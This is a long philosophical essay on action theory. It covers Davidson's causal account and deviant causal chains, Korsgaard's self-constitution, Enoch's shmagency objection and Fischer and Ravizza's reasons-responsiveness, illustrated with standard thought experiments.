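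Davidson agreed that whenever one event causes another, some law covers them, but he denied that the law has to describe the events in the words we use to report them. If a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's newspaper causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's, the relevant laws concern things like wind and pressure, not page numbers. Similarly, the law that covers a woman's wish and her movement may describe both in purely physical terms. Davidson later developed this idea into anomalous monism, the view that every mental event is also a physical event, although no strict laws govern mental events as such. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many commentators think he took the link between causes and laws on faith.

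Davidson's reply still counts reasons as causes, but it revives the problem that Dretske illustrated with the soprano. If the law applies to the woman's belief only as a physical event, the fact that the belief is about rain may matter no more to her movement than the meaning of the soprano's words matters to the glass. Davidson answered that events cause one another however we describe them, so we shouldn't ask which feature of an event did the causing. But we can sensibly ask this about the soprano's singing, because her pitch affects the glass and the meaning of her words doesn't.

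### The climber who lets go

In "Freedom to Act" (1973), Davidson described a case that raises a problem for his own account. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. This want and this belief so unnerve him that his hands go slack and the other man falls. The climber never chose to let go, and he did not let go intentionally.

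The climber meets both of Davidson's conditions. He has a pro-attitude towards getting rid of the weight and believes that loosening his hold would do that, and together these cause his hold to loosen. But he did not loosen it intentionally under any description, so by Davidson's own criterion the loosening was something that happened to his hands, not an action. This is a deviant causal chain, in which a reason causes the behaviour it favours, but not in a way that makes the behaviour intentional.

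The problem is that the climber's horror would have loosened his hands whether or not a looser grip helped him get what he wanted. If he could have got rid of the other man only by gripping harder, the horror of that thought would still have made his hands go slack. The content of his thoughts did play a part, since thinking about lunch would not have unnerved him. But in Davidson's case it is a coincidence that the movement is the one his wish favours.

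Keil shows in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?* that replacing the belief and desire with an intention won't save the account. The climber in the original story hadn't decided to do anything, but we can change the story so that he decides to let go at once and the decision unnerves him before he can carry it out.

A causal chain can also go astray after the agent has acted. In a case Davidson credits to Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at someone and misses by a mile, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the intended victim to death. The man fires the gun intentionally, and his wish to kill causes the death, but it seems wrong to say that he killed the victim intentionally. Following John Bishop, Keil calls the climber's case basic deviance, because the chain goes astray between the mental states and the movement, whereas the gunman's case is nonbasic because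 it goes astray between the movement and its result.

Davidson said that the attitudes must cause the action "in the right way" and despaired, on principle, of spelling out what that way was. If we could list every condition that rules out deviance, we would have a strict law that whenever a person is in a certain state of mind, she performs a certain type of intentional action. Davidson thought there could be no such laws, because we attribute each belief or desire to someone by making the best sense we can of all her attitudes together.

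### Repairs

Many causalists were more optimistic than Davidson. Myles Brand proposed that the mental cause must be proximate, with nothing between it and the start of the bodily process. This excludes the climber, since his nervousness comes in between. But it also seems to exclude everyone else, because something always happens between a person's decision and the contraction of her muscles. Bishop compared a proximate cause to two points next to each other on a line. Brand could allow nerve signals and forbid nervousness, but he would then need to explain why one may intervene and the other may not, which was the original question.

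Alvin Goldman thought that philosophers could leave it to neurophysiologists to describe how wants normally cause movements. But as Keil points out, the neurophysiologists could not begin until someone told them which cases were deviant. The climber's body breaks no law of nature, and his nerves may be working just as a frightened person's usually do.

Christopher Peacocke and Bishop asked instead whether the movement is sensitive to the content of the intention. If a climber who lets go on purpose had intended to release the rope slowly, or with his left hand first, his hands would have moved accordingly. The unnerved climber's hands would have gone slack in the same way whichever of these he had intended. The movement should also vary with what the agent learns. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the unnerved climber's hands would not have moved differently if the rope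 had turned out to be stickier, or if he had realised that a safety latch fastened it to his hips.

Of all the repairs, this one comes closest to explaining what is wrong with the climber's case. It still has trouble with an example Peacocke himself discussed, in which a neurophysiologist reads a man's intentions from his brain and stimulates his nerves to produce exactly the movements he intends. The movements are perfectly sensitive to the man's intentions, yet many people would hesitate to call them his actions. Peacocke ruled the case out by requiring that the causal chain not pass through another person's intentions. That seems a little arbitrary, since we would probably accept an electronic implant that did the same job.

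Keil objects that Davidson cannot use the sensitivity condition, because it depends on what the intention is about, whereas for Davidson one event causes another however we describe them. This is a good reason to think Davidson could not have adopted the condition without changing his view of causation, but other causalists don't have to share that view.

Other repairs rely on guidance, which is the agent's readiness to correct a movement. Frankfurt attributed this readiness to the coasting driver. Setiya's version of causalism already includes guidance, and John Searle requires the content of the intention to remain effective throughout. The unnerved climber's wish does not guide his hands, because nothing in him would have opened them further if they had begun to close. Guidance also seems to explain why sensitivity matters, because a movement the agent guides will respond to what she wants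 and notices.

Guidance is hard to define without presupposing action. Bishop insisted that a causal analysis must not mention exercises of control, because controlling something is already a way of acting. We can meet his demand by describing guidance as a mechanism that detects and compensates for errors, but a thermostat also has such a mechanism. A causalist can answer that in a person the mechanism must serve a belief and a desire, which a thermostat lacks. A causal account may therefore need both guidance and primary reasons, because guidance connects the reason with the movement in the right way and the reason makes the guidance the agent's.

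This doesn't help with the wild pigs, because the gunman can't guide the bullet after he fires, let alone the herd. For this case, Mele and Paul Moser suggest that the result must come about roughly as the agent planned. "Roughly" is hard to define, because plans leave most details open. If a goalkeeper touches the ball but fails to keep it out, the striker still scores intentionally, although she hadn't planned on the touch. Christoph Lumer proposes asking whether the agent would have gone ahead in the same way if she had known about the complication. The striker presumably would have, while the gunman would have aimed better or thought of another method.

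Keil adopts Lumer's question but thinks it raises a problem for causalists. The gunman had no view about pigs before he fired. He can say only afterwards that he didn't mean to do it like that, and what he says afterwards can't have caused the shot. However, Keil also grants that the gunman was already disposed to give that answer if warned about the pigs. It is not clear why a causal theory couldn't mention this disposition, even if the disposition wasn't one of the causes.

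### Whether any repair succeeds

Philosophers have not agreed on a solution to the problem of deviant causal chains. Di Nucci recommends that we stop trying to rescue causalism and start from control instead. Others still expect to find a solution. McDonnell, for example, argues in *The Deviance in Deviant Causal Chains* that such chains break a general rule that a cause must be proportional to its effect.

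Schroeder considers the problem insurmountable and offers another case. A man who half-heartedly intends to go cycling in the summer mentions this to an acquaintance, who tells him that the local bicycle shop is struggling. Out of sympathy, he buys a bicycle there. His intention to go cycling caused the purchase, by way of the conversation, but it was not his reason for it. This case is harder for Davidson than the climber's, because the man buys the bicycle intentionally and has full control of his movements. Davidson had introduced causes to explain what makes something the reason for an action, and the example shows that causing the action is not enough.

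A version of the sensitivity repair seems to handle the bicycle case, though. The man would still have bought the bicycle if he had learned that the model was useless for touring, but not if he had learned that the shop was thriving. So the purchase depended on his sympathy, and not on his summer plans, in the way an action depends on its reason.

John Hyman defends a version of causalism, though he is sometimes taken for an opponent of it. In *Desires, Dispositions and Deviant Causal Chains* (2013) he blames the long dispute on a mistaken view of causation that both sides inherited from Hume, and on a poor understanding of dispositions. He later compared the deviant cases to that of a man who takes a sleeping drug before driving, becomes drowsy, crashes and is knocked unconscious. The drug caused him to lose consciousness, but not by exercising its power to send people to sleep. For Hyman,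 a desire is a disposition and an action done from it is one of its manifestations, so the climber's case is an instance of a general difference between a disposition's manifestations and its side effects. He agrees with Davidson that nobody can define the right way for a desire to cause an action, but denies that this harms causalism, since citing the desire gives a causal explanation in either case.

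Schroeder replies that this account covers desires but not beliefs, and that people cannot observe how their long-standing desires affect them. The man might honestly say that he bought the bicycle for weekend tours when the main cause was a wish to impress the neighbours. If his reason were whichever desire had the right causal history, he would seldom know what it was, yet we normally accept what people say their reasons are. Schroeder is right that we give people this authority, but we also withdraw it when their conduct suggests a different reason, as we might with the woman and her vacuum cleaner. It is easier to understand how people can be wrong about their own reasons if something besides their sincerely giving an answer makes that answer true or false.

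Maria Alvarez objects to both conditions, since like Dancy she denies that reasons are mental states. *Explaining Actions and Explaining Bodily Movements* (Alvarez 2013) extends this denial to the reasons that explain actions. If we say that a gardener waters her plants at dusk because she believes that water evaporates quickly in bright sunshine, we are citing the fact that she believes it. Alvarez also denies that the arm movements caused by brain events are actions. To raise one's arm is to make it rise, and making something happen is not the same as the thing that happens. If that is correct, even a perfect repair would identify only which movements result from actions. Davidson held instead that when someone raises her arm, the raising and the rising are one event. Alvarez leaves open whether reason explanations might be causal in some other sense.

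Critics of causalism face a similar problem. Anscombe's followers hold that the agent's practical knowledge makes her action what it is by being its form, not by triggering it. Paul argues in *Deviant Formal Causation* that this relation can be deviant too, and counts this in favour of the causal theory. Deviance therefore gives us little reason to prefer Anscombe's account to Davidson's. It does show that Davidson's two conditions don't completely define acting for a reason, though he never claimed they did.

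### From belief to language

Davidson's conditions apply only to creatures that have beliefs. He also held that every action is intentional under some description, so a creature without beliefs does not act at all. It might seem obvious that the cat stalking a bird believes there is a bird in the hedge. Davidson denied it. He had already argued in "Thought and Talk" (1975) that only creatures with language can think, and he returned to the subject in "Rational Animals" (1982), where the argument has three premises:

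1. To have any belief, a creature must have a great many related beliefs.
2. To have beliefs at all, it must have the concept of belief.
3. To have the concept of belief, it must communicate with others in a language.

To support the first premise, Davidson discussed Norman Malcolm's example of a dog that chases a cat towards an oak, fails to see it swerve into a maple, and stands barking up the oak. Malcolm thought we could say that the dog believes the cat went up the oak. Davidson pointed out that the oak may also be the oldest tree in sight, and asked whether the dog believes that the cat went up the oldest tree. He doubted that the dog could even think of the oak as a tree unless it knew many general truths about trees, such as that they grow and burn.

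This argument is persuasive about the belief we would express as "the cat went up the oak", but less so about belief in general. The dog may have a smaller network of beliefs, about things that run and places where they hide, for which we have no exact words. Our lack of words does not show that the dog has no beliefs, and Davidson himself did not think the first premise was enough to show this.

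He supported the second premise with an example of surprise. A man believes he has a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and finds nothing. Davidson took the man's surprise to involve more than exchanging one belief for another. The man realises that what he believed was false, so he has a belief about a belief. Davidson argued that nobody could have a stock of beliefs without being open to such surprises, because to believe something is to take it to be true, and this requires some grasp of the difference between what is true and what one merely thinks.

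I expect a sceptic to attack this premise first of the three, and with good reason. A belief can be false without its owner having the idea of falsehood. When a dog finds its bowl empty and searches the kitchen, its expectation has conflicted with a fact and it has adjusted. I see no clear reason why it must also think about its expectation. Small children raise the same doubt, since three-year-olds usually fail the standard tests of whether they understand that another person's belief is false, but hardly anyone concludes that they have no beliefs.

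For the third premise, Davidson used an analogy with measuring distance. A man bolted to the ground can tell an object's direction but not its distance. If he could move, he could take a bearing from a second position and work out the distance. Davidson thought we get the idea of an objective world in a similar way, with another person supplying the second position. Two people react to the same thing and to each other's reactions, and when they talk, each can find that the other disagrees. This gives them the idea of a world that doesn't depend on what either of them thinks.

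Davidson thought that language is sufficient for grasping the contrast between truth and belief, but he admitted that he did not know how to show that it is necessary. He could not see how else a creature might arrive at the contrast. An animal that looks again, or sniffs at what it has just seen, also checks one impression against another. Davidson could reply that the animal only replaces one reaction with the next, but he would need a further argument to show that a creature must talk to do more than that.

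If all three premises are true, neither the spider nor the cat acts, and Anscombe was wrong to say that a bird can land on a twig intentionally. Davidson accepted that we have no better way to explain what a dog does than to cite its beliefs and desires. He did not think this made the explanation true, since someone who knew nothing about engineering might explain a heat-seeking missile's path in the same terms. Defenders of animals have answered him at length, mostly by rejecting the second premise.

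Davidson thus makes language necessary for action, but he does not make commitment the test of it. A creature needs language to have beliefs, but its movements are actions because of the way its beliefs and pro-attitudes cause them, whether or not anyone holds it answerable. A believer must understand that she can be wrong, which is perhaps close to understanding that others may correct her, but this is a requirement on what she understands, not on her standing among other people. The climber might well owe the dead man's family an explanation, but that would not make the slackening of his hands something he did. The carbon copier can make his copies intentionally without practical knowledge, because the right attitudes cause his pen to move. Some critics object that Davidson explains action entirely through a desire, a belief and a movement, and so leaves the agent with nothing to do.

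## Korsgaard's account of action as self-constitution

David Velleman's *What Happens When Someone Acts?* (1992) makes the best-known case that attitudes can produce behaviour while the agent seems to do nothing. Velleman imagines meeting an old friend to settle a small difference. The friend's offhand remarks provoke him, his replies get sharper, and they part in anger. He realises only later that his grievances had hardened, weeks before, into a resolve to end the friendship, and that this resolve had sharpened his replies. His attitudes caused what he said, with nothing like the climber's loss of nerve in between, yet he feels like saying that his resentment was speaking, not him.

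If a person's attitudes can cause a quarrel without him, it is hard to see what he contributes when things go well. Velleman called this the problem of "finding an agent at work amid the workings of the mind", and philosophers now often call it the problem of the disappearing agent. He kept Davidson's causal account and added a motive, the desire to act in accordance with reasons. This motive can stand in for the agent because it supports some of the agent's other desires against others, and because nobody can step back and criticise it without relying on it. *Discussion on The Possibility of Practical Reason* accuses Davidson of conflating acting out of a motive with acting for a reason. A person can do the first without the second, since being moved by something is different from responding to it as a justification.

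Jennifer Hornsby thinks the problem is an illusion. In *Agency and Alienation* she finds it odd that the causal story should be adequate for an addict or a depressed person and need a supplement only when nothing is wrong. She also thinks an inner state is not enough to play the agent's part, because agents are whole human beings. If we start with a woman who can raise her arm, and explain what she does by what she wants and thinks, the explanation never leaves her out. That seems right, but it does less to explain how the quarrel differs from speaking one's mind, which Hornsby treats as a matter of how far a person falls short of an ideal.

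Christine Korsgaard, an American philosopher in the tradition of Immanuel Kant, gave a different answer in lectures from 1992, published as a book in 1996. Her account bears directly on Velleman's problem, though she was not replying to him. She holds that a person makes herself into one agent by acting on principles she endorses, which Korsgaard calls self-constitution. On this view, the agent is neither an extra item in the mind nor complete before she acts.

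### From an impulse to a principle

Korsgaard (1992), in *The Sources of Normativity*, begins by contrasting human minds with those of other animals. An animal's attention is fixed on the world, so that "its perceptions are its beliefs and its desires are its will". People can also attend to their own perceptions and desires. If the woman who vacuums early in the morning notices that she wants to do it to annoy her neighbour, the desire no longer simply moves her. She can ask whether it is a reason to vacuum, and she can't answer that by finding out how strong the desire is.

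If a person reflects on an impulse and decides that it is a reason to act, she has endorsed it. Korsgaard holds that "reason" refers to this kind of success, so we have reasons if our impulses can survive reflection. *The Activity of Reason* (Korsgaard 2009) defines a reason as a ground of belief or action that the person who believes or acts has endorsed. Many philosophers think instead that some considerations simply count in favour of actions, and that we find them by reasoning. Korsgaard objects that this makes it a matter of luck that the reasons we need in order to decide are there when we need them. Her account still allows for mistakes, because people may endorse something that they would reject if they reflected fully and correctly.

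Endorsing a desire requires a principle. The woman can't settle whether to act on her desire by consulting another desire, since she can question that one too. Korsgaard takes the next step from Kant. A will would not be free if something outside it determined what it did, and Kant counted even a person's own inclinations as outside the will. But a will that followed no law at all would be choosing for no reason, so the will has to give itself a law. The categorical imperative is Kant's name for the requirement to act only on principles one could will as laws.

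Korsgaard distinguishes that requirement from the more demanding moral law, which tells us to act only on principles that all rational beings could act on together. A reflective person could satisfy the requirement by adopting the law of doing whatever she most wants at the moment. She would then behave like what Frankfurt called a wanton, a creature with no view about which of its desires should move it. But Korsgaard denies that she would be one, because she would be acting on the principle of treating the desire of the moment as a reason.

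The principle also connects the movement with the whole person. Although it may look to an observer as if the strongest desire wins, it seems to the person deliberating that something over and above her desires chooses among them, and she regards the principle by which she chooses as an expression of herself. This principle usually belongs to what Korsgaard calls a practical identity, a description under which a person values herself, such as being someone's friend or a member of a religion. For example, a woman who thinks of herself as a good neighbour has a reason not to use the vacuum cleaner.

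She may decide to leave it there and then get it out anyway. Korsgaard explains this using Joseph Butler's distinction between power and authority. Reflection often lacks the power to control us, but our guilt when we ignore it shows that we still concede its authority. This authority belongs to the person's own mind and will, whereas Brandom, who also starts from Kant, ties responsibility to the responses of other people. In Velleman's quarrel, the resolve had power over the man although he had never considered whether his grievances justified it. That explains why he feels that someone else was speaking, but it leaves open whether he acted badly or did not fully act.

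### Acts, actions and two standards

In *Self-Constitution*, Korsgaard (2009) turned these ideas into a theory of action that distinguishes acts from actions. An action is an act done for the sake of an end. For example, vacuuming is an act, and vacuuming to have a clean house and vacuuming to annoy the neighbour are two different actions that contain it.

Korsgaard's "Acting for a Reason" (2008) attributes this view to both Aristotle and Kant, and argues that people choose the whole combination of act and end, and that this combination is what has moral value. In *The Sources of Normativity*, she uses a case from Plato to show that moral value depends on how the act and the end fit together. I do wrong if I refuse to return your weapon because I want it for myself, but not if I refuse because you have gone mad. The act is the same in both cases, so it can't be what makes the first refusal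 wrong. The end alone can't be either, since there is nothing wrong with keeping my own weapon because I want it.

Davidson takes the woman's reason to be a pair of mental states that cause her to vacuum, whereas Korsgaard takes her end to be part of her action. In choosing the action, the woman endorses doing this act for that end. To be motivated by a reason, she must therefore have some awareness that this is an appropriate way to respond to her situation.

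According to *Critical Notice of Christine M. Korsgaard Self-Constitution*, to act, on her view, is to constitute yourself as the cause of an end. This yields two standards:

- Efficacy. The agent has to take means that will bring the end about. Someone who puts up a torn umbrella to stay dry does poorly by this standard.
- Autonomy. The movement has to come from the agent and not from some force at work in her. Someone whose hand a spasm closes round an umbrella handle fails this standard completely.

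Korsgaard matches efficacy and autonomy with two of Kant's principles. The hypothetical imperative tells us to take the means to our ends, and following it makes us efficacious. Following the categorical imperative makes us autonomous.

Plato's comparison of a soul with a city helps to explain why autonomy requires unity. If a Spartan attacks an Athenian, Sparta is at war with Athens only if its rulers sent him, because a city acts through its constitution. Korsgaard thinks that a person similarly acts only when her movement comes from the constitution that unites her. An impulse that moves her without her endorsement is like a Spartan who attacks on his own.

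It is puzzling how anyone could constitute herself, since she would apparently have to exist already to do it. Korsgaard answers by pointing to living things. An animal keeps itself in existence by eating and growing, and it needs no earlier self to direct the process. The comparison shows that a process can sustain the thing that carries it out. It is less help in explaining a person's first endorsements, which have to belong to her before she has any principles of her own to make them hers.

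### Willing for this case only

A person could apparently choose without any principle by endorsing an impulse just this once. Korsgaard calls this particularistic willing and argues that it is impossible:

1. Suppose the woman takes her wish to annoy the neighbour as a reason to vacuum today, and thinks that this has no implications for any other occasion, however similar.
2. On the next occasion another impulse may move her, and she will have no principle that favours the one or counts against the other.
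3. She then has no way to distinguish herself from whichever impulse she is acting on. She identifies with each as it arrives.
4. A series of impulses is not an agent, so nobody has willed anything.

The principle she needs can be provisional. She may start with a rule that seems to cover every case and make an exception when she learns that the neighbour is ill, as long as she accepts that exceptions need reasons.

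Korsgaard describes a student, Jeremy, who sits down to study for an examination. He feels restless and goes for a walk, sees a tempting title in a bookshop window and goes in, and meets a friend there who invites him for a beer. At the bar the noise gives him a headache, so he goes home without drinking, and by then his head hurts too much to study. Each step makes sense to him when he takes it, but he accomplishes nothing overall because each new impulse undoes the last.

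In *Universality and the Reflective Self*, Thomas Nagel (1996) asks why the reflective self has to decide anything instead of just watching. Korsgaard can answer that a person who just watches has also made a choice. Nagel also asks why, if the self does decide, it must look for reasons that apply generally, and this is harder to answer. In *Practical reason and the unity of agency*, Garnett (2011) doubts that Korsgaard's argument against particularistic willing succeeds.

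The third step looks like the weak one. This morning the woman may have considered several impulses and rejected all but one. That seems enough to distinguish her from the impulse she acted on, even if she draws no conclusion about what to do tomorrow. Anscombe's man who idly draws circles on a napkin has no policy about doing so, but the drawing is still his action. Jeremy's evening suggests only that an agent needs some lasting principles, not that every action needs one, since someone who willed everything in this way could hardly finish anything that took longer than a few minutes.

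### How other animals act

Korsgaard holds that creatures without reflection can also act. When a cat sees a bird, the bird appears to it as something to chase, and the cat's instincts determine how it responds. Korsgaard calls the appearance an incentive and treats the instincts as the cat's principles. Learning can extend and refine these principles. Because they belong to the cat's own nature, a movement they govern comes from the cat as a whole, so we can attribute the chase to the cat.

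A cat does not choose its principles and can't ask whether it should chase birds. People are aware of the principles on which they act, and Korsgaard infers that they control those principles. So a person is responsible for her principles in a way that a cat is not. The cat is still an agent, because reflection distinguishes two kinds of agent rather than agents from things.

Korsgaard thus agrees with Frankfurt, against Davidson, that a creature can act without language. Unlike Frankfurt, she also explains what makes the guidance the creature's own. It comes from the instincts that organise the animal's life. But on her definition the cat does not act for a reason, because it has endorsed nothing. Dretske would say that a cat that has learned to stalk does have reasons. He and Korsgaard may disagree less than it seems, since he asks whether the content of a state explains the movement, while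 she asks whether the animal accepts that content as a justification.

Korsgaard needs something other than reflection to exclude the thermostat and the pupil. A thermostat perceives nothing, and the temperature it maintains matters to the people in the house, not to the device. The pupil's response is as much a part of an animal's nature as stalking is, but it doesn't depend on how things appear to the animal. That seems a reasonable place to draw the line, though some cases will be hard to classify. If each of the spider's steps were a separate reflex, it would be unclear whether anything appeared to the spider as something to walk towards.

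### Defective actions

Korsgaard argues in the later book that the function of action is to constitute the agent, and that only morally good action can do this. One objection to the standard of autonomy is that if an action must make its agent autonomous, and wrongdoing does not, then a wrongdoer seems not to act at all, and we could hardly blame her for something she did not do.

Korsgaard replies that the standards that make something the kind of thing it is are also the standards by which it can be good or bad. A house is meant to provide shelter, so one that lets in the rain is a bad house, but it is still a house, and its builder was building a house badly rather than doing something else. Bad actions are similarly defective as actions. Following Plato, Korsgaard describes people governed by the love of honour, the love of money, or a single obsessive desire. They have a kind of unity,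 and so they act, but their unity lasts only as long as circumstances don't set their ruling motive against the rest of them.

Allowing that action comes in degrees makes blame possible. It also fits Velleman's example of the quarrel, which seems neither a mere happening nor quite the man's own doing. But it creates a difficulty, because if people can act while flouting the categorical imperative, then acting does not require them to obey it. Korsgaard can reply that anyone who acts is at least trying to make herself a unified agent, just as a bad builder is trying to make a house, and that she is therefore subject to the standard she fails to meet.

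This works only if moral failure is a failure of unity. Shakespeare's Iago pursues Othello's ruin patiently and adapts his plan to every setback, and it is hard to say how he is less unified than an honest man. To show that he is, Korsgaard needs a further argument that a person cannot treat something as a reason for herself without also giving weight to the reasons of others. We can accept her account of what an action is without accepting that argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions* places her account among several theories that contrast full-fledged action with "mere activity", and such a contrast can be sound even if Iago's scheming counts as full-fledged action.

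### Catching the bus

People do most things without stepping back to reflect. Hornsby describes someone who puts on her coat, leaves the office and buys a newspaper before catching the bus home. She hardly deliberates and expresses no deep values, yet nothing is wrong with her agency. Hornsby meant the example as an objection to Velleman, but it applies equally to anyone who thinks that each action requires an act of endorsement.

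Korsgaard does not think so. When she calls the human mind reflective, she means a structure that makes thoughtfulness possible, not thoughtfulness itself. The commuter could ask whether to take the bus, and probably would if she heard that the drivers were on strike. In this respect she is like Frankfurt's driver, who guides the car downhill without touching the controls.

On this reply, ordinary actions still count as actions, but some mere behaviour may count too. A person fidgeting with a sweet wrapper also has a reflective mind, and she would also stop if she noticed and saw some reason to. Her capacity for reflection therefore does not explain why she catches the bus for a reason but does not fidget for one. Korsgaard would presumably say that the commuter has an end and takes the bus for the sake of that end. That is plausible, but then the end explains much more of the difference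 between the two cases than the endorsement does.

*Agency and Normative Self-Governance* suggests another way to treat such cases. Someone may respond to the justifying force of a consideration without judging it to be a reason, and if so she can act for that reason without endorsing anything. This suggestion requires us to explain normative reasons in other terms. It also removes Korsgaard's ground for denying that a cat acts for reasons, so her critic would have to find a different ground or concede that it does.

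### Enoch's shmagent

In *Shmagency revisited*, Enoch (2011) calls the family of views that ground normativity in norms, standards, motives or aims constitutive of action "constitutivism". Korsgaard's view and Velleman's mature position both belong to this family. In *The Possibility of Practical Reason*, Velleman (2014) argues that action has its own aim, which determines what counts as success in action as such.

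David Enoch (2006), in *Agency, shmagency*, had already raised an objection to this whole family of views. Suppose Korsgaard is right that nobody can act without aiming to constitute herself. Enoch imagines a "shmagent", who is happy to perform "shmactions", which are very like actions but lack this aim. The shmagent asks why he should be an agent instead. The rules of chess determine what counts as winning, but they don't give anyone a reason to play. If we need some further reason to be agents, then what is constitutive of agency cannot be the ultimate source of reasons.

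Luca Ferrero and others reply that agency is inescapable. People can give up chess for another pursuit, but they can't give up agency in this way, because choosing and pursuing anything else would also exercise agency. Even asking for a reason to be an agent exercises agency, so nobody can ask the shmagent's question from outside agency. Enoch answers that inescapability is the wrong sort of thing to supply a reason, since a man who could never leave the chessboard might still have no reason to care whether he won.

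Enoch seems to be right about the man at the chessboard, and some of his opponents agree that constitutivists should not rely on inescapability. In *The Shmagency Question* (2015), Matthew Silverstein argues that philosophers on both sides have misunderstood where agency's constitutive norm gets its authority. He denies that this authority depends on agency somehow validating itself. Hille Paakkunainen goes further in *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism*. She holds that the nature of agency can give agents authoritative reasons to act even if there is no reason to be an agent. A man who became a father by accident may have had no reason to become one, but he still has reason to feed his child. Enoch could respond that the father's reason comes from the child's needs, not from the definition of fatherhood, so the analogy does not settle the matter.

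The dispute is about where norms get their authority, and Korsgaard could be wrong about that and still be right about what action is. But the shmagent also raises a question about her definition of action. Enoch describes him as someone who understands a demand, asks for a reason to comply with it, is not satisfied by the answers and carries on as before. Most people would call that acting for a reason. If he can do all this without trying to constitute himself, action does not require self-constitution. If he can't, Enoch has described an agent rather than a shmagent.

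## Responsiveness to reasons

Enoch's shmagent can follow an argument even if he isn't trying to constitute himself, and a good enough argument would presumably change what he does. Perhaps acting for reasons requires no more than that. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza gave a detailed account of this kind of sensitivity in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They assumed that people act, without trying to define action or agency, and asked what control a person must have over an action to be morally responsible for it. This leaves open whether their answer can also serve as a criterion of agency.

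### Control without alternatives

Frankfurt cast doubt on the natural view that people are responsible only for what they could have avoided, using a kind of example that philosophers still argue about. In one version, Jones decides to keep some money. Unknown to him, the Devil is watching and will make him keep it if he shows any sign, such as a furrowed brow, that he is about to do anything else. Jones gives no sign, so the Devil does nothing. Jones could not have done otherwise, but he kept the money for reasons of his own, and he seems as responsible as he would have been without the Devil there.

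Fischer (2006), in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, distinguishes two kinds of control. Regulative control requires real access to alternatives, which Jones lacks. Guidance control depends only on how the action actually came about. A person has it if the process that leads to her action (the "mechanism", such as ordinary deliberation) is her own and is moderately responsive to reasons. Guidance control is more demanding than Frankfurt's guidance, which even a spider has over its legs as it walks, though nobody would hold the spider responsible for where it goes.

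On the original account, a person makes a mechanism her own by taking responsibility for it. She must see that her choices affect the world, accept that she is a fair target for attitudes such as resentment, and base this view of herself on the evidence. Mele objected with the case of Phil, a philosopher who believes that nobody is really responsible for anything. Phil still cares about other people's welfare and acts accordingly, and Mele thought Phil was plainly responsible for what he did. Fischer later said he was willing to drop the requirement that people see themselves as fair targets. If he is right to do so, a person can be morally responsible, and so can act, without accepting that others may hold her to account.

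### Three strengths of responsiveness

Receptivity is the capacity to recognise the reasons there are, and reactivity is the capacity to choose and act on the reasons one recognises. To find out whether a mechanism has these capacities, Fischer and Ravizza keep the mechanism the same and imagine situations in which there is sufficient reason to do something else. They define three strengths of responsiveness:

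- **Strong:** if there were sufficient reason to do otherwise, the agent would recognise it and do otherwise for that reason.
- **Moderate:** there is a range of situations in which she would recognise sufficient reasons to do otherwise. These situations form an understandable pattern, some of the reasons are moral ones, and in at least one situation she would act on the reason she recognised.
- **Weak:** there is at least one situation in which she would recognise a sufficient reason to do otherwise and act on it.

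Moral responsibility does not require strong responsiveness. A man who knows he should stop after two drinks and has a third anyway is not strongly responsive, but he is responsible for the third drink. Weak responsiveness, however, is not enough for moral responsibility. Todd and Tognazzini (2008) illustrate this in *A Problem for Guidance Control* with someone who buys a concert ticket for $50. Suppose he would recognise a price of $5 million as a sufficient reason not to buy it, but would not recognise $6 million as one. He meets the weak condition, but his grasp of reasons is badly flawed.

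Adding more situations does not solve this problem. In Michael McKenna's example, Edwina would change her mind about helping a man only if he were wearing a Yankees cap, had just been singing a Beatles song or smelled of garlic. She is sensitive to three considerations instead of one, but the three together make no more sense than each one alone. Fischer and Ravizza therefore ask whether the pattern would satisfy a sane and reasonable interviewer who questioned the agent about it. The agent need never explain herself, so long as she is disposed to give an intelligible explanation. The interview resembles Anscombe's question "Why?", except that it also covers situations that never arise.

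### Twenty reasons not to vacuum

Suppose that a woman vacuums at six in the morning, and imagine twenty situations, all about equally close to the actual one, in which she has sufficient reason not to. In some the neighbour is ill, in others a baby is asleep next door, and in four the motor smells faintly of burning. She would miss the reason in those four, because she knows nothing about motors and would not realise that the smell mattered. She would recognise the reason in the other sixteen and act on it in three. In the remaining thirteen, she would carry on vacuuming even though she saw that she ought to stop.

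She is not strongly responsive, because she would fail to stop in seventeen of the twenty situations. She is weakly responsive, since a single success is enough for that. She is also moderately responsive, because her receptivity has an intelligible pattern, it includes moral reasons, and she would react at least once. Changing the example shows which features matter:

| Reasons recognised | Pattern | Reasons acted on | Weak | Moderate | Strong |
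|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 of 20 | Intelligible | 3 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 16 of 20 | Bizarre | 3 | Yes | No | No |
| 16 of 20 | Intelligible | 0 | No | No | No |
| 20 of 20 | Intelligible | 20 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Fischer and Ravizza set no numerical cut-off for receptivity, so sixteen out of twenty is not a pass mark. They say that how much regularity to require is "a matter of judgment". It is hard to see how they could have set a cut-off, because the proportion would depend as much on which situations we listed as on the woman herself. There are indefinitely many possible situations, and we could raise her score by adding twenty more in which the neighbour is ill, or lower it by adding twenty more with faulty motors.

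Someone can be excellent at recognising reasons and still miss the one that matters. Todd and Tognazzini describe Tony, who slaps you to amuse his friends. He can recognise anyone else's pain as a reason not to slap them, but inexplicably he cannot recognise yours. If his pattern of recognition is regular enough, he is responsible for slapping you, although he could not recognise the reason against it. If the pattern is too irregular, he is not responsible even for slapping Jessica, whose pain he does recognise as a reason.

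Todd and Tognazzini consider the claim that anyone who can recognise one reason can recognise every reason, or at least every reason of the same type. The stronger claim is implausible, and the weaker one fails if Tony is blind to pain of every kind but sees all other reasons. They recommend also requiring that the mechanism be able to recognise the reason actually present. By that standard, the woman is not responsible for ignoring the motor if it smells of burning on the actual morning.

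### The same mechanism

All these definitions require the same mechanism to operate in the imagined situations, so we need to know what counts as the same mechanism. Suppose the woman vacuums out of habit, half asleep, but would stop and think if her neighbour knocked on the wall. If the mechanism is the habit, it may not be responsive, since thinking replaces it as soon as a reason turns up, but if the mechanism is a habit that thinking can interrupt, it is responsive.

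We can get almost any answer by choosing how finely to describe the mechanism. If the description includes every detail of what happened in her brain that morning, the same mechanism could hardly have led to anything else, so nobody is ever responsive to reasons. If it covers anything her brain might do, it also covers what her brain would do under a neurosurgeon's control, and the definitions no longer distinguish her control from his.

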